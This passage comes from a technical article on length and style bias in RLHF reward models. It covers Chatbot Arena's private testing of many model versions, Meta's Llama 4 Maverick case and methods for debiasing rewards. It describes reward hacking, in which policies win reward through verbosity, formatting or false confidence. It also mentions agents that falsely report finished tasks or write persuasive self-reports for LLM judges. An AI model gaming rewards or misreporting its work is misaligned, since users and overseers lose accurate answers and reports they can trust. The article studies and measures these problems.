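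Using a reward model that favored longer answers may have helped on the Arena, but the evidence is weak. Over all nine reward models, the correlation between accuracy on pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and the final score is about −0.36, which could easily be chance. InternLM2 7B was the least accurate on these pairs, choosing the shorter answer less than half the time, and the model tuned with it came third. The model tuned with OffsetBias, which was trained on data designed to remove such biases, came fourth and improved on the original by 22 points.

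Frick and colleagues also checked for the influence of style by applying style control to the tuned models' Arena scores. Agreement with voters then predicted the scores slightly less well, while the ability to recognise correct answers to maths, coding and knowledge questions predicted them as well as before. We would expect this if some of the agreement with voters came from favouring the same styles, but the difference was small.

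The experiment used DPO on answers that the original Llama had written, so the policy never wrote new answers for the reward model to score. Reinforcement learning, or several rounds of DPO, would have given the policy more chances to exploit a reward model's errors. The ranking of the nine might then have been quite different.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Most developers finish with several candidate versions of a model, and the Arena lets them test these privately to find out which one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for such tests by collecting battles from January to March 2025 and asking unnamed models who had made them. It attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all in March, just before the company released Llama 4. Another 16 from Meta appeared on the Arena's leaderboard for models that process images. It attributed 10 private versions to Google.

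Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so these counts are approximate. The team also points to a week in November 2024 when a Gemini model took first place, a new version of GPT-4o overtook it six days later, and another new Gemini took the lead the day after that. Developers can't build a new model in a day, so Google was probably testing several at once.

Publishing only the best of these versions inflates its score. Suppose a developer tests $N$ versions, and version $k$ gets the estimated score $\hat\beta_k$. If the versions are equally good on average and votes contain any randomness, *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that

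$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\ldots,\hat\beta_N)\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

for any $N$ of at least 2. The Bradley-Terry regression assumes that it receives a fair sample of each model's results, and the published version's results are the luckiest of a batch.

Arena and the audit team disagreed mainly about the size of the effect. The audit's simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These gains depend on how much the simulated versions' scores differ. If the scores are normally distributed, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies a standard deviation of 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 versions implies 27. Arena objected that the team had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

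Both sides can be right, because they seem to be measuring different things. A version can come out on top because it was lucky or because voters really do prefer it. Let $s$ be the standard error of each score, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the versions' true scores, and $c_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The average gain from picking the best then splits into two parts:

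$$c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}=\underbrace{\frac{c_N\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}}_{\text{lasting}}+\underbrace{\frac{c_N\,s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

With 3,000 votes, a third of them ties, a version's score has a standard error of about 5 points. If 50 versions are equally good, the winner's score will be too high by an average of $c_N$ = 2.25 standard errors, or about 11 points. This matches Arena's estimate, which therefore seems to include only the effect of luck.

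For 27 versions, Meta's number, $c_N$ is about 2.0:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Average gain from picking the best | Lasting part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 points | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 20 points | 41 | 39 | 2 |
| 40 points | 81 | 79 | 1 |

Luck matters only if the versions are nearly identical, and Arena is right that its effect disappears as new votes come in after release. Any advantage a version gains by suiting voters' tastes remains, because later voters have the same tastes as those who voted during the test.

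Cohere's trial is consistent with both parts. It submitted the same small model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena noted that the margins of error overlap, and the 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. Cohere also submitted two versions of a larger model that did well on different tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Chance is a less likely explanation for this 38-point gap, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

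Arena considers a lasting gain in score a benefit, because testing has helped the developer find its best model. This is fair when the versions differ in how well they answer. But they may differ mainly in style, and Arena estimated in a 2024 regression that one standard deviation of extra length adds 43 points. A developer choosing among 27 versions could gain that much by picking the wordiest, and the gain would persist in new votes.

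### What the two sides proposed

The audit recommended that the Arena publish the score of every version a developer tests and cap the number of versions, for example at three at a time. For three versions, $c_N$ is 0.85, so this cap would reduce the gain from selection by more than half compared with testing 27. A developer could still test three versions, withdraw them and test three more, so the cap wouldn't achieve much unless all the scores were public.

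In its reply, Arena outlined a smaller change. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the winner's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This would correct for luck in the winner's score but would not remove the lasting gain from choosing the best of many models.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle. It also said it had tested nine versions for Cohere, two to three times as many as for labs such as xAI and OpenAI, but that comparison leaves out Meta. The two sides also disagreed about whether the option to test several versions had been clear to everyone. The audit found no private models from academic labs, which suggests that some developers either didn't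 know about the option or had nothing to test.

The April 2026 rules openly extend private testing to every provider, so providers no longer gain an advantage from knowing about an unadvertised option. A company that can afford to build 27 versions still has an advantage over one that can afford two.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for Arena votes came from Meta. On 5 April 2025 it released Maverick, a Llama 4 model that anyone could download, and announced an Arena score of 1,417. This put Maverick in second place, 149 points above Meta's previous flagship, Llama 3.1 405B. A model with that lead would win about 70% of battles between the two. But Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which it had not released.

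People who tried the experimental version on the Arena found it chatty, long-winded and fond of emojis. The downloadable Maverick wrote more plainly. After others noticed the difference, a Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all types of custom variants and had optimised this one for chat. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves, and updated its policies, saying it aimed to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

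LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it placed 32nd.

Controlling for length and formatting had already lowered the experimental version from second to fifth. The two versions were thirty places apart, so length and formatting can't explain most of the difference. Controlling for tone and emojis too lowered the experimental version further. Some of the remaining gap may come from kinds of charm that no regression measures, and some from better answers in conversation. No published experiment separates these explanations.

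Meta may have trained the experimental version to please voters, selected it for doing so, or both. It is plausible that Meta picked it from the 27 private versions from the month before because it had the highest score, but the scores of the other versions aren't public.

The clearest problem was that the score described a model people couldn't download, which would matter even if every vote was right. According to the audit, nothing at the time guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one a developer offered to the public. A rule against such mismatches is much easier to enforce than one against pleasing voters, because anyone can compare the two versions' answers to the same prompts. Under such a rule, a company can still tune its model for the Arena, but it has to give its customers the same chatty model.

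### The Arena as a business

Arena now earns its money by helping developers understand these votes. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI labs and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform, based on visitors' feedback. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue reached 100 million dollars in June 2026. This income depends on how much evaluation customers use, not on recurring subscriptions. By June 2026, visitors had submitted more than 10 million evaluations.

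Reuters reported in January 2026 that the valuation of the company that runs Arena had tripled in about eight months, to 1.7 billion dollars. In October the company raised another 200 million at a valuation of 3.1 billion.

Arena says its site attracts tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the October funding. Most visits must therefore end without a vote. Voters may have different tastes from other visitors, and a developer who trains on the votes learns only the voters' tastes.

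The company has also begun to measure things that votes measure poorly. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes a shift from human preference toward factual accuracy and the abilities of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) in areas such as coding and document analysis. Along with the funding, Arena released an Alignment Index, which covers whether a model does things the user never asked for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely says that it has finished a task (which Arena calls deceptive completion). In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

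These measures should be harder to game with style alone. A cheerful summary with neat headings might earn a vote from someone who doesn't check the work, but it doesn't change whether the agent fixed the bug. How much harder will depend on who or what checks the outcome. If an LLM judge reads the agent's own report, the agent can still gain by writing a convincing one.

According to IT之家, Arena argues that fixed tests stop working once a model can tell it is being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Critics point out that Arena gets some of its income from the companies it ranks. TechCrunch raises this issue in its headline and refers to the company's claim of "structural neutrality".

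Nothing in the evidence above shows that paying Arena for evaluations raises a model's score. Arena would risk its whole business if it favoured its customers this way, because a score that customers can buy is worth little to anyone. It also sells to companies that choose between models and want an honest ranking.

The other worry is that Arena can help every developer train on the voters' biases, even if it treats all its customers equally. Arena earns more when developers buy more evaluations, and a detailed account of why a model loses votes helps a developer win more of them. Everyone benefits if the developer uses it to fix factual errors, but if the model loses because its answers are short and plain, the developer learns to make them longer.

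## Correcting the reward and the training

Researchers have tried to remove length and style bias at four points: in the preference pairs, in the reward model's design, in a finished reward model, and during policy training. Shortening answers is fairly easy at any of these points. It is harder to stop rewarding padding, such as a history of prime numbers for someone who asked whether 91 is prime, while still rewarding the extra lines a model uses to work through a calculation.

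### Changing the training pairs

Ordinary votes rarely compare two answers that differ only in length. Counterfactual augmentation adds such pairs to the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which they labeled the version with more of an unwanted trait as worse. Fine-tuning on these pairs cut the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed overall accuracy on RewardBench.

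In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) varied length and content separately. They took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or cutting filler. Others kept the length but damaged the content, for example by swapping out a correct detail. After filtering, the team had about 940,000 new pairs.

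They then used a small reward model to look for preferences that depended on length. When the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, they shortened A to B's length, or lengthened B to A's, and scored the pair again. If the preference flipped in more than half of these comparisons, they treated the pair as length-biased. This happened with 47% of the pairs. They made two kinds of training example from each biased pair, one in which B is preferred to the shortened A and one in which A is preferred to a damaged version of itself of the same length.

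The original label favoured A, but a reward model scored B above the shortened A. If GPT-4o-mini dropped something useful while shortening A, the label may have flipped because of the lost content and not because of a length bias.

The corrected 3-billion-parameter reward model no longer favoured long answers. On Arena votes where a much shorter answer had won, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. But on RewardBench, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, and its accuracy on chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

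Surprisingly, the reward model trained with damaged answers still produced a better policy than the original reward model. With PPO, the length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, the ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and answers were 45% shorter. Perhaps the reward model learned from the damaged answers to recognise vague or clumsy text, which helps in training but does little to raise its RewardBench score.

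To reweight existing pairs instead of adding new ones, Wang and colleagues estimate susceptibilities, which measure how a model's behaviour would respond to a small change in its training data. They start from an ordinary reward model and sample many slightly altered copies of its weights. For each copy, they record the loss $\ell_j$ on every training pair and the loss $\phi$ on each part of RM-Bench. The Easy part contains comparisons in which the correct answer has the richer style, and the Hard part those in which the incorrect answer does. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to pair $j$ is

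$$\chi_j(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\;\ell_j-L\big)$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. If the loss on a pair tends to be high in the same copies as the loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard. The team calculates the weights that should lower the loss on Hard and raise it on Easy, then trains a new reward model with them. About 5% of the pairs get a negative weight. For these pairs, the team swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so the new model trains against the original label.

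In the earlier comparison, the reweighted model gained about 14 points on Hard and lost about 14 on Easy. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 also fell by 1.4 points. Accuracy fell most on requests that a model should answer but might refuse for safety reasons, dropping from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy part.

The team traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on Hard. The correction had penalised length that readers wanted because they needed the answer.

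Setting separate targets for each subject mostly avoided this problem. The loss on Easy shrank to 5.6 points and the gain on Hard to 10.2, but the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3. The method also takes a lot of computing. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Wang and colleagues reused the weights successfully on a smaller and a larger Gemma model, but on Llama 3.1 8B the weights raised accuracy on Hard by only 2.8 points.

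### Separating length inside the reward model

ODIN, a 2024 reward model design, learns separate scores for quality and length. It trains their sum to predict the preferences and discourages the quality score from correlating with length. It then discards the length score.

Forcing a quality score to be uncorrelated with length removes more than padding. Suppose content and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The closest score to content that doesn't correlate with length is

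$$\text{content}-0.5\times\text{length}$$

Answers one standard deviation longer than average contain, on average, half a standard deviation more content. Their average score is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as for answers of average length. The score correctly penalises an answer that is longer without saying more, but long answers as a group get no credit for their additional content.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object to a different assumption in ODIN, that reward rises linearly with length. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias. It then trains a small second network to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. Finally, it trains the reward model on the preferences again, with an added penalty if the model's scores correlate with the small network's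 predictions. The two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time, so that the small network's predictions keep up with the changing reward.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly, so a linear penalty can overcorrect long answers. If the bias adds 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a 300-token answer gets 2 points too many, but a penalty of 0.02 points per token would subtract 6.

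Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's public assistant conversations and tested how often each reward model chose the preferred answer:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Gemma 2 9B, all pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
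| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM made accuracy much more even and barely lowered it overall. When it labelled the pairs for DPO, the Qwen model's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and its length-controlled win rate over the starting model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. With ODIN, the win rate was 58.9% and answers averaged 244 tokens.

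ODIN did much worse in Kim and colleagues' test. Its policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with 17.0% for the model before PPO. Neither team's result is a neutral assessment, because both were comparing ODIN with their own competing method, and Kim and colleagues had rebuilt ODIN on a different base model.

### Editing a finished reward model

A team using someone else's reward model may not have the data or money to retrain it. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the model's last layer. This layer computes the reward by multiplying each number in $h$, the model's internal representation of the answer, by the corresponding weight in $w$ and adding up the results.

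BiasReducer first learns to detect seven traits in the internal representations: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It learns from measured differences between answers in the Skywork pairs and, for every trait except hedging, from rewrites that change the trait on purpose. For each trait $a$, it then finds the direction $C_a$ in which the representation tends to move as the trait increases, and changes the weights to

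$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

With λ = 1, the new reward no longer correlates with the detected trait in the Skywork data. With a larger λ, the correlation changes sign.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, the weights are $w=(2,1)$, and the length direction is $C=(1,1)$. Then $w\cdot C=3$ and $C\cdot C=2$, so λ = 1 gives $w'=(0.5,-0.5)$. The edit changes both weights, so if either number also carries information about content, the edit changes how the reward model scores content.

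BiasReducer picks the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by more than 2 percentage points. For each new dataset, it then chooses up to four traits to correct, based on how strongly the reward varies with each trait and how much the edit would change the scores. It doesn't use data on which answers people preferred, so it can't determine whether a trait affects the reward for a good reason.

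Liu and colleagues tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared BiasReducer with two ways of training the models further. The table gives average accuracy, with the better of the two training methods:

| Test | Original reward models | Further training | BiasReducer | Gain from BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard part | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
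| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench, superficial quality | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

They then trained two small language models with GRPO, using the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers to 100 new prompts:

| Model and reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
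|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward prevented most of the increase in length, and quality was as good or better. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, since the difference for Qwen is four answers out of 100. The Mistral model was also a favourable choice, because the edit had improved it more than any other model on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench.

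CIRM adjusts neurons inside a reward model while the model scores an answer. To find them, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ran 500 examples through a reward model and looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. CIRM then fixes these neurons at their median values for every new answer, so they can no longer respond to these traits.

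The team applied CIRM to two reward models: GRM, with 2 billion parameters, and FsfairX, the model with the strong preference for bold text. CIRM fixed 1.7% of GRM's neurons and under 0.1% of FsfairX's. Most neurons that tracked these traits were in the early layers. The team also had each model pick the best and worst of five answers. GRM's best answer was longer than its worst in 54.9% of pairs before CIRM and 51.7% after. For FsfairX, the share stayed at about 63%, so CIRM did not reduce its length bias in this test.

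### A test that only the shorter answer can win

Arena-StyleConflict, the test with BiasReducer's largest gain, consists of 1,000 real Arena votes. Liu and colleagues began with 140,000 votes and kept English conversations with a single question, no code and a clear winner. From these, they kept only pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. Before editing, four of the five reward models agreed with the voters only 20% to 36% of the time, and the fifth agreed 50.7% of the time.

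These scores are low, but even an unbiased reward model can score below 50%. Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 pairs, the question calls for detail and the longer answer has a 75% chance of winning. In the other 200, the longer answer has a 40% chance. A reward model that always picks the likelier winner is right about 600 of the 800 and 120 of the 200, or 72% overall, which is the highest accuracy possible with this information.

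If we keep only the pairs that the shorter answer won, 320 remain, 200 from the larger group and 120 from the smaller one. The same reward model is right about 120 of them, or 37.5%. A model that always picks the shorter answer is right about 100% of them, but only 32% of the original 1,000.

The selection lowers the score of any model that gives length a positive weight, because the longer answer is always wrong in this test. Reducing that weight can correct mistakes but can never cause new ones, so even a correction that goes too far will look like an improvement. For one of the five reward models, BiasReducer chose λ = 1.5 for length on this test, enough to make the length correlation negative.

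The low scores suggest that the original models relied on length or formatting, and people preferred the shorter answers in these pairs. A matching set of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer would show whether the edit also made the models reject longer answers that people preferred.

### Penalising length during policy training

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ for each unit of length:

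$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$$

Under the earlier formula for the ideal policy, this changes the shift in average length from $a\sigma^2/\beta$ to $(a-\alpha)\sigma^2/\beta$. In the example where the reward rose by 0.01 per token and answers grew from 200 tokens to 250, a penalty of 0.006 per token would limit the average to 220 tokens. A penalty of 0.015 would shorten it to 175, whatever the question. Penalising length can also make a model more overconfident.

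Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with a penalty of 0.001 per character, so that 1,000 extra characters cost one point. They used each version of the reward to label pairs for DPO, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on them and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results on AlpacaEval:

| Reward used for labelling | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
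| GRM | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM with length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| GRM with CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM improved both win rates in this table, while the length penalty lowered the ordinary win rate. But the penalty beat CIRM on the length-controlled rate, both here and when the team trained Gemma 2 9B. CIRM's answers were about as long as those from the uncorrected rewards, so which method looks better depends on how much one trusts GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers.

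DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, so Park and colleagues built one into the loss. If the policy maximises $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ with the usual KL penalty, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x)$$

As before, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}+\alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big)\right)$$

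The new term makes the policy learn less from pairs in which the longer answer won. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model and both logarithms are zero. With α = 0.005, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 0.5, so length alone gives the vote a probability of 62%. A chosen answer that is 100 tokens shorter subtracts 0.5, and its pair gets about 1.6 times as much weight in the update as the pair won by the longer answer.

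*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this loss on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary DPO, answers became 10% to 13% shorter for the two instruction-trained models, but 7% and 13% longer for the two base models. The win rate against the starting model, as scored by a judge, rose in all four cases, by between 0.1 and 6.9 points. Cai and colleagues used the recommended settings, and a penalty that suits one model may be too weak for another.

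### Which corrections keep useful length?

RM-Bench comes closest to a common comparison. The table shows each correction's change in accuracy in percentage points. Local regression estimates the effect of length from answers of similar length and subtracts it. SteerRM, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, suppresses formatting-related features inside a trained reward model.

| Correction | Reward model | Easy (correct answer has richer style) | Hard (incorrect answer has richer style) | Overall |
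|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Local regression | FsfairX | −28.8 | +30.3 | −0.1 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Length penalty | GRM | −2.7 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| CIRM | GRM | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| Susceptibilities, one target per part | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Susceptibilities, separate targets by subject | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
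| SteerRM | Tulu 3 8B | −5.5 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

None of these corrections produced a large gain on Hard without a loss on Easy. The simple length penalty on FsfairX did about as well as SteerRM and the more refined susceptibility method, although the reward models differ. CIRM avoided large losses mainly because it changed little.

A reward model's score on Easy can fall because the model has become less biased. A model that ignored style completely would score about the same on all three parts of RM-Bench, without the extra points on Easy that come from favouring the richer style. But local regression clearly overcorrected. FsfairX scored 59.6% on Easy and 80.1% on Hard after the correction, which means it had started to favour the plainer answer.

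Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that FiMi-RM's lower accuracy on pairs won by the longer answer shows that it has stopped using length as a shortcut. That is plausible, but equal accuracy on both kinds of pair is the right goal only if readers have no reason to prefer longer answers. In the invented example with 1,000 pairs, the best possible reward model was right 88% of the time when the longer answer had won and 37.5% of the time when the shorter one had. Making those figures equal would mean ignoring that some questions call for more detail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it outright.

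A reward model has to consider the question to judge whether a long answer is useful, since a request for an essay calls for more length than a request for a date. Some reward models barely consider it. Cai and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the OpenAssistant conversations, then replaced every test question with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the models made the same choice as before in at least 88% of cases. Swapping in unrelated questions gave similar results.

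Their solution is to pair the same answer with two prompts, one with a length limit and one without. For a chosen answer, they add a limit that the answer breaks and train the reward model to score the answer lower with the limit than without it. For a rejected answer, they add a limit that the answer meets and train the model to score it higher with the limit. Since the answer is the same under both prompts, the model can get these examples right only by relating the answer's length to the request.

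The researchers tested the result by having GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better answer longer and once with it shorter. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 73.1% for a reward model based on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and from 55.6% to 72.4% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. ODIN reached 67.6% and 60.9%, respectively. Training with only one of the two kinds of prompt comparison removed most or all of the gain.

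Cai and colleagues make the most direct attempt here to separate unwanted length from requested length, but most people don't state a word limit. Someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short answer without saying so. Bu and colleagues try to infer such wishes with prompt weighting, but they train it on which answer won. No one in these tests was asked how much detail they wanted before seeing the answers.

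## When removing one bias strengthens another

A correction can stop a reward from favouring long answers and still make the trained model worse. The model may instead learn to earn reward through another trait that the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they argue that the usual tests of a correction can't detect it.

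Those tests score a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in RM-Bench or a batch of held-out votes. The mix of prompts and answers in such a set is the audit distribution. Training changes which answers the model writes, so its own answers form a different mix, the policy-induced distribution. A correction can therefore pass on the audit distribution and fail on the policy-induced one. Traits that are unrelated in the test set may also occur together in the model's own answers.

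### An example with length and confidence

The earlier formula for the shift in length also works for length and confidence. Suppose that both traits have a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's answers and a correlation of −0.6, so longer answers tend to sound less sure. This is plausible, because models can hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain. Let the reward pay $a=1$ per unit of length and $b=0.5$ per unit of confidence, with β = 1. Confidence then shifts by

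$$\frac{-0.6\,a+b}{\beta}=-0.6+0.5=-0.1$$

The table shows what happens if a developer removes the weight on length, or subtracts a penalty so large that the weight becomes negative:

| Weight on length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original reward) | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| −1 (penalty too large) | −1.3 | +1.1 |

In all three rows, the reward is too high for confident answers by the same amount. With the original reward, this has no visible effect because the policy writes longer answers, which hedge more. Once longer answers stop earning extra reward, the policy's answers become more confident.

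A test on fixed answers would show only that the weight on length had fallen from 1 to 0 and the weight on confidence had stayed at 0.5, as the developer intended.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends on the sign of the correlation. If longer answers sounded more confident (a correlation of +0.6), removing the weight on length would also weaken the confidence bias, reducing the shift in confidence from 1.1 to 0.5.

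### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To test this in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO. The reward was the score from the Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each penalty, with different random seeds.

They then asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, where the model only picks a letter.

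| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one, but TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the drop in accuracy. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

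The gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4.

The reward model is a likely cause of the extra confidence, because it is one of the five that Fein and colleagues found to penalise expressions of uncertainty. Deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" from an answer would therefore raise the reward both by saving tokens and by making the answer sound more certain. But Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. They measured confidence on trivia questions that asked for a probability, not in the ordinary answers that the reward model scored during training. They also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy but probably not raise stated confidence.

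The harm also depends on the size of the penalty. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. A penalty of 4 reversed that growth and shortened answers further, but its effects on confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The harm is clear only with a penalty of 8, which made answers much shorter than the starting model's. This resembles the last row of the invented example, where the penalty goes too far.

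The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The four runs with the larger penalty probably differed a lot, since the 95% interval for their TriviaQA accuracy is 29% to 52%. The penalty was also cruder than most published corrections, because it penalized every token equally, regardless of the question. The experiment shows that bias substitution can happen in ordinary preference training, but it doesn't measure how often a more careful correction causes it.

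### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two trained models, one that used the original reward and one that used the corrected reward. They ask whether the answers got better, and whether any unwanted trait changed apart from the one that the developer was trying to correct:

| Quality of answers | No other unwanted trait changed | Another unwanted trait changed |
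|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They place the runs with a penalty of 8 in the bottom right cell, since confidence rose and accuracy fell.

The right-hand column covers more than its labels suggest, because a change in either direction counts. If a length correction also made a model less sycophantic and improved its answers, it would count as a contaminated success under this definition, even though most developers would welcome those changes. Determining whether a correction strengthened another bias also requires checking the direction of the change.

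Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because it removed something useful, such as the extra detail in a long answer. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the correction at several reduced strengths. If any of these beats the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction was removing useful information.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. A length correction fitted to human votes may behave differently from one fitted to an LLM judge's choices, because length may correlate with different traits in the two datasets.

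### Why fixed answers can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the test includes a perfect measure of every answer's quality.

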